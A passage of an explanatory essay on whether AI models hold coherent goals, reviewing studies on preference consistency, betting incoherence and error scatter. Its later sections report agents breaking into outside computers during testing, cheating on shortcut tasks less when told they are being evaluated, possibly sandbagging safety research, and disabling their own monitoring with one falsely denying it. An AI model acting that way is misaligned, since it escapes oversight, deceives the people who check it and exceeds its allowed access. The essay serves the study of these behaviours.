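But the test is much stricter than counting cycles. Suppose a model picks the decent generator over the weekend away 75% of the time and the excellent generator only 70% of the time. The curve fails the test, but the model still prefers both generators to the weekend away, so there is no cycle. Counting cycles tests something like the weak transitivity tested in the animal experiments, while the ladders test something closer to strong transitivity, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

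With 20 trials per comparison, a single changed answer can also create a dip. Ajayi and colleagues therefore fitted the closest curve without reversals to the win rates, and it accounted for about 93% of their variation. A version's place on its ladder also helped predict left-out choices for about 95% of the ladders. So the preferences extend to new versions of an outcome, but only roughly.

A model can also pass by ignoring the ladder, so the pass rate partly measures how decisive the model is. If it always chooses the weekend away, all seven win rates are zero and the curve never falls. Those choices may be coherent, but they reveal little about whether the model's preferences extend to new cases. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was flat. With reasoning, only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any model. A version of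 GLM-4.5 that hadn't yet been trained as an assistant showed a significant trend in 87% of its curves but had a pass rate of only 10%.

Pass rates also varied by subject and were lowest for religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues attribute this to disagreement in the text that models learn from, but the evidence is thin because the test had only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

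### Betting against a model

A trader could exploit a model's inconsistent beliefs as well as its inconsistent preferences. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by placing hypothetical bets against those probabilities.

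In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that the return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the range next to it, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor could exploit this as follows:

1. Buy a bet that pays a dollar if the return falls in the first range, and another for the second, for 78.33 cents in total.
2. Sell a bet that pays a dollar if the return falls in either range, for 81.67 cents.
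3. If the return falls in either range, collect a dollar and pay it out. If not, collect and pay nothing.

The bettor keeps 3.34 cents whatever happens, or about 1.1% of the three dollars staked.

The average guaranteed profit was about 0.2% of the stakes against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and about 20% against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, unlike the economists who answered questions about prostate cancer. But the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100, while the average squared error of the forecasts varied by only about 10%, so one model can be much more exploitable than another without being much worse at forecasting.

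Random variation wasn't the main cause of GPT-OSS-120B's errors, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. A bettor who found one of these errors could therefore exploit it repeatedly. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the errors bigger. The incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked for all 14 probabilities in a single question instead of in separate conversations, but questions from different users would usually arrive separately.

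These errors concern beliefs, so they don't show whether a trader could exploit a model's preferences to extract money from it. They still matter for expected-utility maximization, which requires coherent probabilities as well as a utility function.

### The same choice in a different job

Mazeika and colleagues fitted one utility function to outcomes as different as pets and property rights, but the models' only task was to say which outcome they preferred. The researchers found that translating the question into other languages or adding unrelated text made little difference. They didn't test whether the answers would change if the model had to make the choice while writing a news article.

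*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same choices in five contexts: answering a bare question, and writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models didn't have to play a character, and they could reason briefly about the writing task before choosing A or B.

For 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same across contexts, but the order within a category often changed. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated two lives in one region as worth one life in another when asked directly, a change of that size could make the rate about five to one, or less than one to one.

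Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which had "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, they compared the model's choices between every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Context had the least effect on the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose choices differed significantly in 15 of 60 comparisons. It had the most effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose choices differed in 33. If that pattern holds in other models, greater capability could make answers more consistent within a context but more varied between contexts.

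The AI purchasing agent would show this kind of variation if it paid a different amount to save a day on laptops than on chairs. But a model whose exchange rates vary could still be maximizing a fixed utility function if that function included how well the text suits its readers. When the model chooses what to put in a Reddit post, it may be choosing what suits the post, not which outcome to bring about. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that its choice will decide which outcome happens, whatever kind of text it is writing. If the exchange rates still changed, it would be much harder to explain the changes with one utility function over states of the world.

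*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also reports that the results of consistency tests on language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

### Do the preferences guide action?

A person who cares about pandas might work harder in a contest if winning would save some. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for the same effect in seven language models.

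They first measured what each model preferred in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving different animals, saving people of different countries, and adopting various policies. They fitted a separate utility function for each model in each domain, 28 in all. These functions predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and never less than 88.9%. But this accuracy doesn't show that one function could describe a model's choices across all four domains.

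The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. The researchers told each model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes attached to them. The researchers collected 8,400 of these comparisons.

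They also made three other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the judges preferred the first entry in each comparison, excluding ties. The last column shows the number of model and task combinations, out of 28, in which the first entry did significantly better.

| Comparison | First entry won | Significantly better |
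|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for a special effort, against no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% | – |

The models' own preferences made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but it would be far smaller than the effect of asking for more effort.

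Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations. The plea for effort improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. Larger differences in utility between prizes didn't lead to larger differences in quality, so the prizes probably weren't too similar. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

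However, the prompts gave no evidence that the sponsor was real, and a maximizer would have no reason to try harder for a prize it didn't expect anyone to pay. The harmful prizes partly answer this objection, because models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, even though they had no more reason to believe that prize was real. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful things, so these models may have been reacting to harmful words without weighing consequences. The study also left out the most advanced models because of cost, and measured only the quality of writing.

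Preferences seem to influence what models do when they face an explicit choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment carried out the tasks they chose. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and which requests they refused. But those preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks.

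To act on its preferences in the writing competition, a model had to connect the outcome it ranked highly with the quality of its own work, without being asked to choose between the prizes. A global utility maximizer would make that connection whenever it expected better work to bring about something it valued. A more convincing test would let an agent verify the stakes, for example by checking that earlier donations had arrived, and then divide limited computing time among several projects. If the agent consistently gave more time to projects whose success would bring about outcomes it ranked higher, even when nobody mentioned those rankings, its utilities would predict both its answers and its actions.

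## How AI agents err and behave on long tasks

A model's mistakes are also evidence about whether it maximizes anything. An agent competently pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend should make errors in the same direction every time, while the errors of an agent with no stable goal should vary between attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error was of each kind and found that errors became less consistent the longer models worked.

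### The same mistake or a new one

Their measure uses the split of error into bias and variance that explained why simple heuristics can beat regression. The difference is that they gave one finished model the same question many times, without retraining it. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)},$$

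where $i$ runs over the questions. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors every time, and 1 if its errors average out completely.

Suppose two coding agents attempt the same repair many times, and ten automatic tests check each attempt. Both fail two tests per attempt, but the first always fails the same two, while the second fails a random pair. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the second agent averages 0.8 on every test, so its squared bias is $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$ and its variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$.

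| Agent | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Fails each test 20% of the time, at random | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Fails each test 5% of the time, at random | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 95% |

The third agent is the best of the three and has the highest error-incoherence. If an agent fails each test at random with probability $q$, its error-incoherence is $1-q$, which rises as the agent improves.

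Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They used science and general-knowledge quizzes, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions.

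This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes scattered errors, because a model may reason for longer when it has already gone wrong. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

### Larger models

Whether larger models made more consistent errors depended on the difficulty of the questions. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their remaining errors were less consistent because bias fell faster than variance, although the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

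*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, cites the paper's results for another family of models, Gemma 3. As these models grew, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The critique argues that the abstract gave too much prominence to the cases where larger models were less coherent. The abstract does say that the effect of size depends on the experiment, but a reader could easily conclude from it that errors usually get more scattered as models grow.

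The clearest increase with model size came from an artificial task. The researchers wrote a program that moved step by step toward the bottom of a bowl-shaped mathematical function, which curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. They trained models of various sizes to imitate the program's steps. Each model then had to make the whole descent by itself, starting each step from where its last one had ended.

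Larger models got closer to the bottom, but a greater share of their remaining error was variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. According to the critique, the small models missed the bottom because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming for something else. That seems right. Bias in this experiment mostly reflects a lack of skill, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a skilled system is to have the wrong goal.

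### What scattered errors say about goals

An agent can give scattered answers on a quiz and still have consistent preferences, just as an archer with unsteady hands can aim every arrow at the bullseye. Conversely, an agent that pays three dollars to go from A back to A on every attempt makes a consistent error but has cyclic preferences. The errors in GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts were similarly consistent, so a bettor could have exploited them repeatedly.

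The critique's main complaint is that the paper switches between its technical definition of "incoherent" and the word's ordinary meaning. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper's abstract now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

Because the measure is a share of the error, it also leaves out how often a model fails. In the critique's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes hardly any errors and could be extremely good at achieving its goals. One of the researchers replied that developers are already working to reduce errors of every kind, so the open question is what the remaining failures will look like. On this view, a system that schemed against its developers would count as biased,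 since it would consistently produce an outcome they didn't want. But the measurement would detect this only if the system schemed during the test. If it answered the quiz correctly and pursued a different goal later, it would show neither bias nor variance.

Scatter is also easier to remove than bias. The researchers had o4-mini answer each question in the science quiz 320 times and averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers would reduce the total error of a model with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16 from 0.20 to 0.08. An agent can't average real-world actions such as sending an email, but it can check a draft before sending it. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help too.

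Newer agents must already be much steadier, at least on some tasks, than the models in the study, which date from 2025 and have since been replaced. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that the length of the tasks frontier models could finish doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, tasks become 16 times longer in 16 months. An agent that makes fatal mistakes at random and finishes half of its 100-step tasks has about a 0.7% risk of a fatal mistake per step. To finish half of all 1,600-step tasks, it has to reduce that risk to about 0.04%, by making fewer mistakes or catching more of them in time. The remaining failures could still be mostly scatter.

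Even consistent errors don't have to come from a goal. Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to have a team of six AI agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that passed review at an experimental venue for AI authors. Some recurring problems fit the "hot mess" picture, such as plans that drifted and agents that lost track of earlier decisions. But the agents also tended to fall back on defaults from their training data and to declare success despite obvious failure. Those are biases, though an agent that keeps using a familiar method isn't pursuing that method as a goal.

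Hägele and colleagues describe a kind of bias that could become more important. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will get closer to maximizing that reward, and most of its remaining error will come from the difference between the reward and what the developers wanted. The researchers think their own tasks had little of this problem, since a quiz answer is either right or wrong. Agents doing open-ended work may have much more of it.

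### Strong at proofs, weak at judgment

By late 2026, the best models were very good at problems whose answers people can check. *GPT-6 Astra*, from OpenAI, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, followed in November. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof alarmed many people in the industry.

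The same generation of models did badly at judging research ideas. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, a test released in August 2026, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The benchmark took several steps to build:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
2. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They had about six minutes per proposal.
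3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

Scores from other researchers agreed with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did detectably better than guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from chance. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), newer models scored near or below chance.

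Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. Position also affected models' choices among portfolios and tasks. Models gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions had told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

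The "right" answers in this test are quick opinions about machine-written proposals. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A low score therefore shows that a model doesn't share these researchers' taste, but the model might not choose worse research. Other evidence does point the same way as the low scores. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

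In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

The contrast appears within AI safety research too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best training methods significantly reduced all ten. The agents could try an idea, see the score and try again, whereas nobody can quickly score a choice between two research proposals. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check success, so these models' abilities depend partly on where developers could give them clear feedback.

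### Uneven abilities and divided goals

An agent's abilities can differ between domains even when its goals don't. Suppose the AI purchasing agent predicts laptop deliveries well but chair deliveries badly. It will waste more money on chairs. Yet if someone tells it exactly when each shipment will arrive, it may pay the same amount to get either one a day sooner.

To test goals separately from ability, an experimenter should therefore tell the agent what each option will lead to. Mathematics tests and TASTE don't do this, so a global utility maximizer could produce the same uneven results. In domains where it was incompetent, its mistaken beliefs would make its behavior hard to predict from its utility function.

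An agent that seems unable to do a task may instead be unwilling to do it. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), a machine-written summary of an OpenAI report, suggests that the model completed fewer tasks when they were presented as safety research.

### One goal, or too much persistence?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers during testing, as Taylor (2026) recounts in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. METR's report on the OpenAI case, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came out in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored,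 more than stealing the answers.

Hundreds of agents worked together on something nobody had asked them to do, which "hot mess" describes poorly. But the agents were in contact, so their behavior is closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones. Their apparent aim also came from the task. An agent trying to do well in an evaluation has a reason to find out how it will be scored, but only until the evaluation ends.

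What looks like extreme persistence in this one task could occur in every task if the agent's goal were to get the highest possible score from whoever is grading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, observes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, even when the user wanted something else. A model like this would have the kind of bias that Hägele and colleagues expect from badly chosen rewards.

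Some tasks have a shortcut that earns full marks without doing the work. Such tasks can help distinguish a score-seeker, which will take the shortcut, from an agent that persists too much in its assigned job, which will finish the work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often two models took the shortcut in one such task, with and without a sentence telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

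| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The results are tentative, since peralice did the work in a couple of days and chose a task on which the model often cheated. They also have two possible explanations. A model that always chose whatever it expected to score highest would behave well when it expected its conduct to be graded, but so would a model with one set of habits for behavioral tests and another for ordinary work. As with the starlings, a single change in the environment can't distinguish a maximizer with a particular belief from a system with a fixed rule.

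If models behave differently when they suspect a test, other evidence about their goals becomes less reliable. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's published audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, up from 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

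In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that the company said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent determined to finish a job might well remove anything that seemed to be in the way. But an agent with a long-term goal of its own would also have a reason to weaken monitoring, whatever its job. The false denial fits either explanation, because both kinds of agent might want to avoid being stopped.

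Incident reports can't show how common such behavior is. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by mid-October, but calculating a rate would also require the number of uneventful runs. The public cases are also only those that somebody noticed and the company chose to disclose. Investigators who infer motives from what agents write also have to allow for the possibility that agents misreport what they did.

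Each report also describes what agents did in one setting, whereas a global goal should show up in many. Suppose investigators observed one model working as a purchasing agent, a programmer and a research assistant. If it bullied suppliers in the first job, tampered with tests in the second and invented citations in the third, it could be overdoing each task or seeking high scores in all of them. But if it weakened the monitoring of its behavior in all three jobs, even where the monitoring didn't interfere with the work or affect its score, neither explanation would fit well, and a goal of its own would become much more likely.
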